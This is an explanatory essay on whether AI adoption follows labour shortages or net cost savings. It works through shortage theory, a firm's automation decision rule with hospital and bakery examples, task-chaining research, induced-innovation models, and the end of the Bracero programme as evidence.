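# Does automation go to jobs with worker shortages or to the tasks that are cheapest to automate?

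## Why would AI go where workers are scarce?

Automation means that a machine or program does a task that a person did before. A task is a unit of work within a job, such as writing a patient note, and machines seldom take over all of a job's tasks at once. Often the person still does the task with the machine's help, which economists call augmentation. A machine can also be a complement, meaning an input that raises the value of a worker's labour instead of replacing it. David Autor's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) gives an example of automation and one of a complement. Phone navigation apps automated the street knowledge that London cab drivers spent years memorising. Radar and two-way radios made air traffic controllers' skills valuable, because without this equipment controllers could do little more than watch the sky.

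Artificial intelligence (AI) can do or help with many tasks that earlier software could not, but firms cannot introduce it everywhere at once. Some economists, politicians and business leaders expect it to go mainly where workers are scarce, because an employer who cannot fill a job has the strongest reason to automate it. A rival view is that firms automate whatever saves them the most for the least cost and trouble, and that the supply of applicants matters little. AI should displace few people if the first view is right, but not necessarily if the second is.

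### The scarcity argument

The argument starts from demography. Autor points out that everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 has already been born, and that without a massive change in immigration policy the rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs". In Germany, a much-cited case, the employer-aligned German Economic Institute expects 9.8 million people to reach working age by 2036, about 4.3 million too few to replace those who leave, according to the Irish Sun's *Ageing population threatens German labour market with 4.3 million worker gap*. Two years earlier the institute had put the gap at about three million. Skill gaps add to the shortfall. *From symptoms to solutions*, an OECD chapter on labour shortages across mostly rich countries, reports that hiring became harder over the past decade above all in high-skill sectors such as finance and information technology,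 where training takes years.

Unfilled jobs make automation more valuable. A firm with an empty post may turn away orders, pay overtime or close early, so a machine that does the work avoids those losses as well as saving a wage. Proponents conclude from this that AI will mostly fill gaps and support workers who are hard to find, and leave plentiful ones alone.

Versions of this case were common in 2026. In June Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI could be a "game changer" in cities with a labour shortage (Devaraj, *AI can be ‘game changer’ in cities like S’pore*, 2026). *Germany’s AI rollout is being sold as a fix* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Germany, short of hundreds of thousands of skilled workers a year, was presenting its fast-rising use of AI as a partial fix. The Cyprus Mail's *Can AI fill Cyprus’ worker gap?* (2026) said that people fear AI will leave them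 without jobs, but that unfilled jobs are the more immediate danger. For Britain, *Britain's NEET crisis and the factory retirement cliff are the same problem* (Hall, 2026) suggested that AI could help young people take over from retiring skilled workers. Jonas Prising, who runs the staffing company ManpowerGroup, said that AI "is not replacing jobs" and spoke of a "talent-scarce world" (HCAMag, *AI skills top list of hardest-to-find capabilities for employers worldwide*, 2026).

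A shortage of workers does not mean that AI can do the work that goes undone. An ageing country needs carers and builders, and a program that drafts letters cannot do physical work such as lifting a patient. Autor mentions Japanese retailers that responded to their labour shortage by shortening opening hours, installing avatars and hiring foreign students, and only the avatars were automation.

### Autor's version

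Autor's own argument is about expertise, though people often confuse it with the argument about filling vacancies. Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competency needed for a particular task, and it earns a premium when it is necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both keep moving vehicles from hitting people, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380, because few people can do the controller's job and nearly anyone can do the guard's.

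Earlier computers, which followed explicit rules, took over much clerical work and made the judgement of doctors and lawyers more valuable. AI learns from examples, so Autor thinks it can support judgement itself, and could let people with a good foundation of training do some of the tasks that only elite experts do now. His example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a further degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. A group of American nurses and doctors created the occupation in the early 1960s in response to a growing shortage of primary care physicians. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000.

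In this case, scarcity did change who does what, but the scarce workers' tasks went to other people, with some support from electronic records. The shortage was not enough on its own, because the change also required new training programmes, a certification scheme and a long fight with the American Medical Association over the law.

The AI studies that Autor cites are about a narrower question, whether AI improves workers' performance. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that suggested replies raised customer service agents' productivity by roughly 14%, and that novices with the tool reached in three months the level that otherwise took ten. This is good evidence that AI can narrow a skill gap, but little evidence of where firms will choose to use it. Call centres are also an unlikely place to find scarce experts. Results were worse for radiologists, who are scarce experts.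 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave them AI predictions at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the doctors in the study, but the quality of diagnosis did not improve because the doctors did not know when to trust the tool.

Autor calls the thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable", so it is not a prediction that firms will send AI to the hardest-to-fill jobs. It also assumes that AI mainly advises a human decision-maker, which becomes less true as systems come to finish whole tasks alone.

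### What a shortage is

Employers who want more workers can offer more money, so economists ask why shortages last. Arrow and Capron (1959) gave the classic answer in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, written when Americans worried about a lack of engineers and scientists. They define a shortage as posts staying vacant at the salaries that similar workers currently earn. It becomes a "dynamic shortage" when demand keeps growing faster than supply. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, lists their three causes: a rapid and persistent rise in demand, a supply of workers that responds weakly to pay, and slow reactions, because firms take time to notice that they must pay more and workers take time to notice the better offers.

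The mathematics is in a companion paper, Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, and for a single occupation it is short. Let X be the shortage, the number of workers firms want minus the number available at the current wage w. Arrow assumes that the wage rises in proportion to the shortage:

dw/dt = kX

Here k is the speed of reaction. Suppose that demand grows by e workers a year, and that each extra dollar of pay narrows the gap by m workers, since more people apply and firms want fewer. Then:

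dX/dt = e − mkX

Starting from zero, the shortage grows until it levels off at e/(mk), while the wage ends up rising by e/m a year. The shortage persists because the wage needed to end it keeps rising. Suppose demand for engineers grows by 1,000 a year (e), each $1,000 increase in salary closes the gap by 500 (m), and firms raise salaries by $500 a year for every 1,000 engineers they lack (k). The shortage settles at 4,000 engineers and salaries rise by $2,000 a year. If firms respond to the shortage twice as strongly, it halves to 2,000, but salaries still rise by $2,000 a year.

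So a shortage can last for years, even if everyone acts sensibly, as long as demand keeps growing. In this model, a shortage always comes with rising pay. If employers complain of a shortage for years while wages stay flat, their complaints have some other cause.

### Are employers just refusing to pay?

Many economists suspect that reported shortages reflect poor pay and conditions more than a lack of workers. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* argues that trouble hiring at the wages and conditions on offer is poor evidence of a shortage lasting years or decades. The Cato Institute's *There Is No Labor Shortage* makes a similar objection from the free-market side, arguing that a country might benefit from more car mechanics and fewer philosophers without having a labour shortage. Some of the data fit this view. In ManpowerGroup's 2026 survey, as reported by HCAMag, 72%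 of employers had difficulty filling roles, but only 19% were raising wages. The OECD finds that less productive firms, which tend to pay and train less, report more shortages, and that around 40% of transport firms blame long or unsociable hours.

If a firm advertises a job at £13 an hour and will not pay £15, the vacancy is not evidence that it would pay £16 for a machine to do an hour of the same work.

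There is an important exception, because an employer who raises pay to attract recruits may, as Veneri notes, have to raise it for existing staff too. Suppose a care home has ten carers on £13 an hour, and an eleventh would come only for £14. Hiring that person costs £14 plus a £1 rise for each of the ten others, or £24 an hour. A machine that did the work for £20 an hour would be cheaper, even though £20 is far more than the wage. An employer who refuses to pay more can therefore still have a strong reason to automate, so the objection, though often right about the word "shortage", does not settle what firms will do.

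### Three ways to measure it

Surveys of employers give the highest estimates of worker shortages. ManpowerGroup asked 39,063 employers in 41 countries, and the share reporting difficulty filling jobs in its surveys rose from 40% in 2016 to a peak of 77% in 2023. But Veneri observes that employers may complain only because candidates fall short of their ideal. Firms may also complain in the hope of getting public money.

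Vacancy figures can differ greatly from employers' reports of shortage. *How to define labour shortage*, by Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, reports that more than 80% of Hungarian industrial firms complained of shortage while vacancies were barely 2%. Complaints often came from firms paying below the market rate. Vacancies, however, can understate shortage, because some firms stop advertising for workers they do not expect to find. Even a healthy labour market always has some vacancies. The main American survey also counts vacancies by industry, whereas a good comparison with AI use would need counts by occupation.

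Wage growth is the measure of worker shortages closest to Arrow and Capron's theory, and the hardest for employers to exaggerate. However, it misses shortages where pay cannot rise, such as those of mathematics teachers on a fixed public pay scale.

Few occupations meet several measures of shortage at once. Veneri looked for American occupations in which, between 1992 and 1997, employment grew at least 50% faster than average, wages rose at least 30% faster, and unemployment was at least 30% below average. Although these were good years for finding shortages, only 7 of 68 occupations met all three criteria. Veneri found independent reports of a shortage for just one of the seven, special education teachers. Veneri admits that the thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. Still, a study may find AI "in shortage occupations" because of how it measures shortage.

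### Deployment and reward

Scarce workers may not gain from the AI they get, although the scarcity argument usually includes the claim that they will. In the engineers example, if AI takes over enough tasks that demand for engineers grows by 400 a year instead of 1,000, the shortage settles at 1,600. Firms have filled the gap, but the engineers' yearly raise falls from $2,000 to $800. If AI is a complement and demand grows by 1,500 a year instead, salaries rise by $3,000 a year and the shortage widens to 6,000.

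The model counts workers rather than output, so it leaves out the case in which each engineer gets more done and earns more. But it shows why the claim that AI will fill shortages and the claim that scarce workers will benefit need separate evidence. Autor's version has the same tension. Letting nurses do more of what doctors do helps nurses and patients, but Autor expects it to reduce doctors' monopoly power.

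### What "cheapest" means

The rival account, that firms automate what is cheapest, is easy to misrepresent because it has several meanings. One is that machines replace the lowest-paid workers. Low pay is a poor guide to what firms automate, because a low wage leaves little to save and much low-paid work, such as cleaning, is physically difficult for a machine. Another is that firms start with whatever costs least to automate. But a tool that summarises emails may save almost nothing, even though it costs almost nothing to switch on.

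The claim that automation goes to the cheapest tasks is worth testing as a claim about net saving, which is what the firm saves minus what the change costs. In this sense, a task is cheap to automate if automating it costs little compared with what it saves, and the people who do it may be very well paid. Veneri's account of hiring lends the idea some support. Employers who cannot fill a post generally try the least expensive response first, such as advertising more widely, asking for overtime or lowering the entry requirements. When American hospitals ran short of registered nurses in the late 1980s, they gave more of the work to nursing aides and other staff. Veneri was not writing about machines, but employers can choose any of these responses instead of a machine.

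The two accounts overlap because a shortage raises the saving from automation, but they differ on how much. If the difficulty of automating tasks varies enormously, and shortages add only modestly to the saving, AI will go to the tasks that are easiest to automate, even if every manager would like to start with the vacant jobs.

### What each account predicts

| What to look at | If scarcity steers AI | If net saving steers AI |
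|---|---|---|
| Occupations that use AI most | Those with long-unfilled posts and fast-rising pay | Those with many tasks that software can do and staff can check cheaply |
| Jobs with plenty of applicants | Little use of AI | Heavy use wherever the tasks suit it |
| Two firms doing the same work | The one that cannot hire adopts sooner | Hiring trouble makes little difference; data, software and scale matter more |
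| A sudden loss of workers | Firms automate the jobs that lost them | Firms automate only where a workable machine is at hand |
| Employment after adoption | Vacancies fall and few people lose work | Hiring falls even where workers are plentiful |

Some popular examples, such as programmers' heavy use of AI, fit both explanations. The OECD lists information technology among the sectors where shortages remained high at the end of 2024, and software work is done on a screen, which makes it easier to automate. A better test is to compare jobs that are hard to fill and hard to automate, such as hands-on care, with jobs that are easy to fill and easy to automate, such as routine office work.

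Adopting AI can also cause a worker shortage. AI skills topped ManpowerGroup's 2026 list of the hardest skills to find, and the OECD finds that digitalisation made hiring harder between 2010 and 2019. If a firm adopts AI and then cannot find people to run it, a survey will record both AI use and a shortage, even though the shortage did not prompt the adoption. The clearest evidence therefore comes from a labour supply shock, a sudden change in the number of available workers that the technology did not cause.

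## How does a firm choose which task to automate?

Economists usually describe the decision to automate as a comparison of costs. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) models a firm that gives a task to a machine whenever a worker would cost more. The saving is large if the machine is very productive and the skills it replaces are scarce. Wages in this model adjust until every employer can hire, so scarcity matters only by raising pay. Many real employers cannot hire at the wage they offer, and they must also spend money fitting a machine into their work before it saves anything. A rule for a single firm therefore needs one term for the difficulty of hiring and another for the cost of fitting the machine in.

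### The decision rule

An hour of work costs the firm the wage, w. A shortage adds losses such as missed orders, and the amount per missing hour is the shortage cost, s. The care home that would have to spend £24 on an extra hour of work, when its carers earn £13, has a shortage cost of £11. (If the shortage has already pushed up pay, that rise belongs in w and should not count twice.)

A machine does the same hour of work for c, which covers running the machine and the time people spend checking its output and correcting mistakes. Each hour that the machine takes over therefore saves w + s − c. The firm multiplies this by H, the hours of work the task takes in a year, and subtracts the yearly integration cost, F:

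yearly gain = H × (w + s − c) − F

Integration cost is the fixed cost of fitting the technology into the firm, including data access, software, redesigning the work and legal approval. A firm that pays $1.2 million for a system that lasts four years can count the cost as $300,000 a year, ignoring interest.

A hypothetical hospital is short of nurses but has no trouble hiring clerks. It is considering automating billing queries, nurses' notes or bedside care.

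| | Billing queries | Nurses' notes | Bedside care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work a year (H) | 100,000 | 60,000 | any number |
| Wage (w) | $22 | $45 | $45 |
| Shortage cost (s) | $0 | $15 | $15 |
| Machine's cost per hour of work (c) | $4 | $12 | $150 |
| Saving per hour (w + s − c) | $18 | $48 | −$90 |
| Yearly integration cost (F) | $0.3m | $0.9m | any amount |
| Yearly gain | $1.5m | $1.98m | a loss |

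Automating nurses' notes brings the largest gain because nurses are scarce. If they were easy to hire, automating their notes would gain only $1.08 million, less than automating billing. Automating notes gains more than automating billing only once the shortage cost passes $7 an hour, so the scarcity argument is right to that extent.

The hospital most needs nurses for bedside care, but a robot that could wash and lift patients would cost $150 for every hour of nursing it replaced. The robot would lose money at any shortage cost below $105 an hour, and recovering the integration cost would require a still higher one. The shortage changes which affordable tasks the hospital automates first, but it does not make an unaffordable task profitable to automate.

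A shortage can decide whether a firm automates a task that is close to breaking even. Setting the yearly gain to zero gives the shortage cost above which a project pays, c − w + F/H. For a smaller hospital with 20,000 hours of notes a year and the same integration cost, that is $12 an hour. The project would lose $240,000 a year if nurses were easy to hire and gain $60,000 if the shortage cost were $15 an hour. Shortages will strongly influence where AI is used only if many tasks are this close to breaking even.

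The small hospital may keep the system after the shortage ends. *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), by the economist W. E. G. Salter, explained why firms keep using old equipment next to new. *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes* summarises the explanation, which is that old equipment only has to cover its running costs, while new equipment has to cover its total costs. If the hospital has already spent most of F, the notes system still saves $33 an hour without any shortage. So a temporary shortage can lead to lasting automation, provided the firm expected the shortage to last long enough to justify the investment.

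### What goes first

Even the large hospital might not start with its nurses' notes, because the same few people, who know both the software and the hospital, may have to carry out every project. Suppose the time each project takes them is proportional to F, with billing taking three months and the notes nine. If they start with the notes, the hospital waits nine months for the billing system and loses $1.35 million in savings. If they start with billing, it waits three months for the notes system and loses $0.72 million, so billing should come first even though its yearly gain is smaller.

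The choice here depends on the saving per dollar of integration cost, which is $6 for billing and $3.20 for the notes. Automating the notes first would make sense only if the shortage cost of a nurse's hour reached $57, which is more than the wage. A firm with many possible projects and few people to carry them out will therefore tend to start with the ones that are easy to integrate.

The example probably overstates the shortage's importance because it keeps c fixed. Nurses would have to check their own notes, and a shortage raises the cost of that time too, which cancels part of the extra saving. On the other hand, the rule counts each freed hour as worth the full wage, which is most plausible where there is a shortage. A hospital with empty posts can use a nurse's spare hour at once, whereas one with enough nurses has to cut staff or find them other useful work.

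### The bakery and the camera

The hospital's numbers are invented, but researchers have made detailed estimates for computer vision, which is software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) identified 420 tasks in the American economy that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for damage or reading medical scans. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work had to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost with the pay of the workers it would replace, both measured over five years.

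The simplest example is a small bakery. Bakers spend roughly 6% of their time checking that ingredients have not gone off, which a camera with trained software could do instead. With five bakers earning $48,000 each, the bakery would save about $14,000 a year. A full system would cost an estimated $1.765 million to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. Even a bare-bones version, with free data and free computing, would cost $165,000 in engineering at the start and about $123,000 a year afterwards. The five bakers spend about 600 hours a year on this task, so the shortage cost would have to be more than $200 an hour for the bare-bones version to break even.

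Most firms, like the bakery, had vision tasks that would cost more to automate than they would save. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, and at the costs of the time, firms could profitably automate tasks making up only 23% of that pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

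One of Svanberg and colleagues' robustness checks can be used to estimate the effect of a worker shortage, although they did not design it for that purpose. When they assumed that an AI system was worth twice the pay of the workers it replaced, the share worth automating rose from 23% to 30%. A shortage cost as large as the wage has the same effect in the decision rule, because it also doubles the value of an hour's work. So even a severe shortage in every occupation at once would have made only a modest difference.

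The labour bill a firm could save by automating varies widely from task to task. For some vision tasks in small firms, it is too small to justify a $1,000 system. For others, it would justify spending more than $100 million, because the workers are well paid, spend much of their time on the task and work for large firms. Doubling the value of an hour of work is a small change compared with that range. Sharing a system between firms matters far more, because each firm pays only part of the fixed cost. Svanberg and colleagues found that with a single national system for each task, it would be worth automating tasks that account for 88% of the pay for vision work.

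These estimates are now out of date because they use prices from 2023 and assume that a firm pays to train a system on each task separately. Even then, the forecasts depended heavily on costs. If the cost of a system halved every year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026.

### Doing part of a task

A firm can automate only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier study, lets firms choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the rest of the work to people. Good accuracy is often cheap, but each further improvement costs more than the last, so many firms do best to buy a system that still needs people to complete the task.

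Firms stop automating earlier when the task is more complicated. In one set of calculations, a small system that had to choose between two categories saved 80% of the labour, but one that had to choose between 500 saved only 35%. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual work, and mostly deal with a handful of categories, such as whether a bag looks suspicious. Nearly all of that work would be worth automating if firms in the same industry shared a system. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual work, but have to tell apart some 250 kinds of animal or plant. Less than half of their visual work was worth automating, and no part of it was worth automating completely.

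Li and colleagues found that for firms that build their own systems, only 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay, was worth automating, 8.4% partially and 2.4% fully. Sharing a system within an industry raised the total to 96.7%. The 10.8% is lower than the earlier study's 23% because the method changed, not because AI became more expensive. Li and colleagues took their prices for data and computing from the earlier study, so neither figure shows what AI costs in late 2026.

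The effect of sharing is more useful for understanding AI today, because firms can now start from general models that others have trained. This removes much of F, but firms must still adapt the model to their own business. Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* describes this "last mile" as a cost that favours big firms. Svanberg and colleagues gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted software to recognise its own spare parts in customers' photographs. No outside supplier was likely to have enough pictures of them. They also doubted that many firms would quickly agree to use the same system, because companies resist change and guard their data. The 88% and 96.7% are upper limits because they leave out the cost of adapting a shared system to each firm.

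### Why neighbouring steps go together

So far the rule treats each task separately, but the cost of checking a task often depends on how the tasks before and after it are done. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the drafting, the data scientist checks the draft. If AI also finds and analyses the data, the data scientist can still make just one check, on the finished report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain.

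The drawback of a chain is that a mistake at any step spoils the result. Suppose prompting the AI to do a single step and checking its output takes t minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability q. If the worker repeats the request until it succeeds, the expected time is t/q. For a chain, each attempt still takes the worker t minutes, but every step has to succeed, so the expected time is t divided by the product of the steps' success probabilities.

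If each round of prompting and checking takes 10 minutes (t) and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time, the data scientist would spend about 33 minutes prompting and checking when the AI does the finding, analysing and drafting separately. This falls to 10/0.9³, or about 14 minutes, when the AI does all three as one chain.

Now suppose that the data scientist could find the data by hand in 8 minutes, less than the 11 minutes that this step alone would take with AI. Giving AI the full chain would still be faster, because it avoids a handover. The full chain takes 14 minutes, against about 20 if the human finds the data and AI does the other two steps. A comparison of single tasks would miss this and leave the data search to the human. The full chain remains the better choice unless the AI's success rate at finding the data falls below about 61%.

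Jobs with the same share of steps suited to AI can therefore differ in how much they gain from it. A lecturer does the research, slides and examples together when preparing a class, so AI can do them as a chain. A tutor does similar work between a student's questions, which leaves few steps to chain together.

Demirer and colleagues tested the idea on American occupations, using records of what people do with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The steps that people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. AI did fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered through a job. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do the step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring ones. This last result is the most convincing because it makes it less likely that neighbouring steps go to AI together merely because they are similar. However, a language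 model put the steps of each occupation in order, and the records show what Claude's users do, which may differ from what a firm would choose.

The theory also assumes that a firm only needs to check the final output. But a report can read well and still use the wrong data. Where mistakes have serious consequences, a firm may want someone to check the intermediate steps too, which would remove much of the advantage.

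Chaining makes it harder to use AI exactly where workers are scarce. If a hard-to-fill task falls between steps that only a person can do, the firm has to pay for checking that single task. A firm may also automate a task with plenty of applicants simply because it is next to tasks that AI already does.

### Jobs with few tasks

Firms also have a much stronger incentive to automate tasks in jobs that consist of a few core tasks. Imas and Shukla (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, give the example of a hypothetical task that costs $10 million to automate. If it is the only task in a job that still needs a person, automating it saves the firm the worker's whole wage, but if 19 other tasks remain, the firm still needs the worker.

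Imas and Shukla give the example of a long-haul truck driver, whose work is mostly driving because other people often do the loading and logistics. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living. Many warehouse jobs, such as picking and packing, also consist of only a few tasks. A management consultant does research, data analysis, presentations, client meetings and other work, so a firm with software that makes the slides still needs a consultant. The consultant scores higher than the driver on measures of exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, but Imas and Shukla think the driver may be more likely to lose the job.

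The argument is weaker for large employers. A firm with 20 consultants that saves each of them 5% of their time can, in principle, do the same work with 19. The argument is strongest where a firm has only one or two people in a job, or where colleagues cannot easily take over each other's work. Narrow jobs have another advantage for the firm because each task takes up more of the worker's time, so H is larger for the same number of workers. Svanberg and colleagues' results also reflect this. The case for the bakery's camera would be much stronger if the bakers did nothing but inspect ingredients.

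A reader commented under the essay that jobs with many tasks could still disappear suddenly. Firms might see little reason to automate the last of 20 tasks until others have automated the first 19, but a strong reason after that.

The number and order of tasks in a job have little to do with how hard the job is to fill. Transport firms do complain of shortages, so driverless trucks would fit both the shortage and the cost explanations, but firms would automate picking and packing even if they had plenty of applicants.

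### From adoption to invention

The decision rule considers only machines that already exist. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks made the classic argument that scarcity also affects what people invent. When labour becomes expensive relative to other inputs, he argued, the change in prices "is itself a spur to invention", especially of ways to use less labour. Economists call this induced innovation.

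Salter objected that firms want to reduce their total costs and have no special reason to reduce labour costs, because a dollar saved on electricity is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. When wages rise, a firm welcomes any invention that makes production cheaper, whether or not it saves labour.

Salter was right that firms want to cut total costs, not labour costs in particular, but higher wages can still encourage labour-saving inventions, as Hicks concluded. Suppose that an inventor could, with the same effort, develop a device that saves a firm 100 hours of labour or one that saves it $2,500 of materials. At a wage of $20 an hour, the firm would pay more for the device that saves materials. At $30, it would pay more for the one that saves labour.

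The objection matters more when some tasks take more effort to automate than others. If nobody knows how to build a robot nurse, the high cost of nurses may lead to better billing software, because that is the easiest way to reduce the hospital's costs. The two accounts of automation therefore also differ on which technologies get developed, before any firm chooses what to adopt.

There is also a reason why scarcity could discourage invention. A new tool earns more if more people use it, and a scarce occupation may have few people in it. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out which effect wins. In the main version of the model, a company develops a technology and sells it to firms. Let L be the number of workers, θ the level of the technology and C(θ) the cost of developing it. Output depends on both workers and technology, and Acemoglu writes it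 as G(L, θ), leaving other inputs aside. The company improves the technology until a little more of it adds as much to output as it costs:

∂G/∂θ = C′(θ)

When workers become scarcer, the left side rises or falls depending on the sign of ∂²G/∂L∂θ. If the sign is negative, better technology lowers the marginal product of labour (the output that one more worker would add), and scarcity encourages innovation. If it is positive, better technology raises the marginal product of labour, and scarcity discourages innovation.

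If a technology makes an extra worker less valuable, an extra worker also makes the technology less valuable, because the two effects are mathematically symmetrical. A driverless truck is worth less in a country with plenty of drivers, so losing drivers increases the reward for inventing driverless trucks. A better ultrasound scanner, by contrast, makes each person trained to use it more productive. With fewer such people, its maker sells fewer scanners and has less reason to improve them.

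In one of Acemoglu's examples, technology moves tasks from labour to capital, and the best level of technology is θ = 1 − L^(1/3), where L is employment. When L is 1/64, θ is 0.75 and the wage is 4. A minimum wage of 5 reduces employment to 1/125 and raises θ to 0.8. Innovation responds to the higher wage, as Hicks expected, but technology advances by only about 7% while employment falls by nearly half. Other assumptions would give different numbers.

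In most standard models of economic growth, technology raises the marginal product of labour, so worker scarcity slows innovation. In models where machines take over workers' tasks, scarcity tends to encourage innovation, though not in every version. Acemoglu shows that wages can rise over time even if each new advance lowers the value of an extra worker when firms adopt it, so the long rise in wages since industrialisation supports the standard models less than it seems to.

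Scarcity encourages the invention of technology that makes extra workers less necessary. If a tool instead makes an extra nurse more valuable, a shortage of nurses gives companies less reason to develop it. This is a problem for the hopeful form of the scarcity argument, in which AI supports scarce workers such as Autor's nurses. A hospital short of nurses may still be keen to buy such a tool if it already exists, because under the decision rule the hospital considers only its own saving and not the size of the market.

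Under Acemoglu's result, labour scarcity can speed up innovation in one industry and slow it down in another. Nineteenth-century machines may have replaced labour in a way that later technology did not.

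## Have past worker shortages brought in machines?

Economists test whether shortages cause automation by studying places that lost workers for reasons unrelated to machines, such as politics, a flood or falling birth rates. Comparing firms that automated with firms that did not is not enough, because a growing firm may struggle to hire and buy new equipment at the same time. The places that lost workers provide the strongest evidence that shortages cause automation, but nearly all of this evidence concerns farms or factories.

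### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let American employers hire Mexican workers, known as braceros, for temporary manual jobs. After the Second World War nearly all braceros went to farms, and at its height the programme supplied almost half a million a year. President Kennedy's government made braceros more expensive to hire in 1962, and President Johnson's government ended the programme at the close of 1964. The stated aim was to give American farm workers more jobs and better pay.

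Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, searched government archives for the number of braceros in each state. Braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in six states, including California and Texas, in 1955, and averaged about a third across those six states in the late 1950s. Other states had few or none. If the policy worked, wages and jobs for Americans should have grown faster after 1964 in the states that lost the most braceros.

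Farm wages rose across the country in 1965, which the labour secretary, Willard Wirtz, took as proof of success. Over the following years, though, they rose faster in the states that had never had braceros. Few American workers took over the braceros' jobs, and few braceros stayed on illegally. Mexican records show 179,298 leaving for the United States in 1964 and 179,535 returning, and arrests at the border barely increased for several years.

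Surprisingly, wages did not rise. Clemens and colleagues calculated that losing 30% of the workforce should have raised wages by about 12% if farmers had kept the same equipment and methods, or by about 3% if they could buy more equipment but not change their methods. The data rule out wage increases of either size.

Their explanation is that farmers changed their methods, which would hold wages down, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a valley has 100 tomato farms, each of which needs ten pickers by hand or five with a harvesting machine. A harvester costs $5,000 a season and replaces five pickers, so it saves money once the wage exceeds $1,000 a season. With 900 pickers in the valley, 80 farms pick by hand, 20 use harvesters, and the wage settles at $1,000. If 300 pickers leave, farms switch until 80 use harvesters and 20 pick by hand. The wage is still $1,000, because a farmer who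 had to pay more would buy a harvester instead. It rises only if fewer than 500 pickers remain, because then every farm has a harvester and some still don't have enough workers.

The shortage has such a large effect here because all the farms are close to breaking even on a harvester. The example also shows that pay is an unreliable sign of a shortage when a machine is available. Someone who used unusual wage growth to identify shortages, as Veneri did, would have missed the loss of a third of the seasonal workers in these six states.

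### Crops with a machine and crops without

Farmers could only switch to machines if suitable ones existed, and this differed from crop to crop. Tomato picking employed more braceros than any other activity. Manufacturers had offered tomato harvesters since the late 1950s, and the machines roughly doubled the amount each worker could harvest, but few growers bought them while braceros were available. When the programme ended, growers in California, which produced most of the country's tomatoes, adopted the harvester almost at once. Adoption did not jump comparably in Ohio, where the end of the programme made almost no difference to the workforce. The contrast is striking, but Clemens and colleagues found figures for only these two states.

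They had better data on how much of each crop farmers produced. The table compares states that had depended heavily on braceros with states that had not.

| Crop | Machinery at the end of 1964 | Production afterwards in the states that lost most braceros |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | Harvester on sale but little used | Small, short-lived fall |
| Cotton | Machines already picked 78% of the main type | Small, short-lived fall |
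| Sugar beet | Harvesting mechanised; about 40% of farms also thinned and weeded by machine | Larger and longer fall |
| Asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | No comparable machine | Large and lasting fall |

Growers without a machine tried other ways to save labour. Lettuce growers, for example, cut their crop less selectively and packed it with more machinery, but they still produced less. The tomato harvester was too rough for the delicate tomatoes that shops sold fresh, about a fifth of the crop. Citrus fits the pattern less well because its production had begun to fall in 1962.

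These results match the decision rule closely. Tomato growers, for whom a machine was already nearly worth buying, adopted machines quickly after the shortage. The shortage raised the value of automation just as much for lettuce and asparagus, but growers of those crops grew less instead. A hospital with too few nurses and no workable robot is in the same position as the lettuce growers and may have to close beds.

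### Did anyone invent the missing machines?

Growers can only buy machines that already exist, but over time a worker shortage might lead someone to invent new ones. Acemoglu's theory doesn't settle whether it will, because scarcity encourages some inventions and discourages others. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) used the end of the Bracero programme to test whether a shortage leads to new inventions.

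San measured how much 16 crops relied on foreign workers in 1964. The foreign share of seasonal labour ranged from 2% in tobacco to 55% in lettuce. San then used a computer search to match 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing equipment, from 1948 to 1985, to the first crop each patent mentioned. Before 1965, patenting followed similar trends in crops that relied heavily on foreign workers and those that did not. Afterwards, each extra percentage point of foreign labour was associated with 3.3% more patents a year. The average crop had about four harvesting patents a year before 1965, and a crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher gained roughly three more.

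Patenting peaked three to four years after the programme ended and stayed high for at least 15 years. Inventors can hardly have designed all the early machines from scratch in that time, so San thinks some were nearly ready and the shortage encouraged their inventors to finish them. The later patents are better evidence that the shortage led to new ideas.

Crops that used many braceros might have been about to mechanise anyway, perhaps because they needed more labour or resembled other crops that were mechanising. But San found no significant link between a crop's reliance on foreign workers and its labour needs, yields or market size. The result also held when San predicted each crop's foreign share only from how far from Mexico farmers grew it and how many people of Mexican origin had lived nearby in 1940. Still, sixteen crops are a small sample, and a patent doesn't show that anyone built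 a working machine. Lettuce depended on foreign workers more than any other crop in the sample, yet its production in the states that lost most braceros stayed low.

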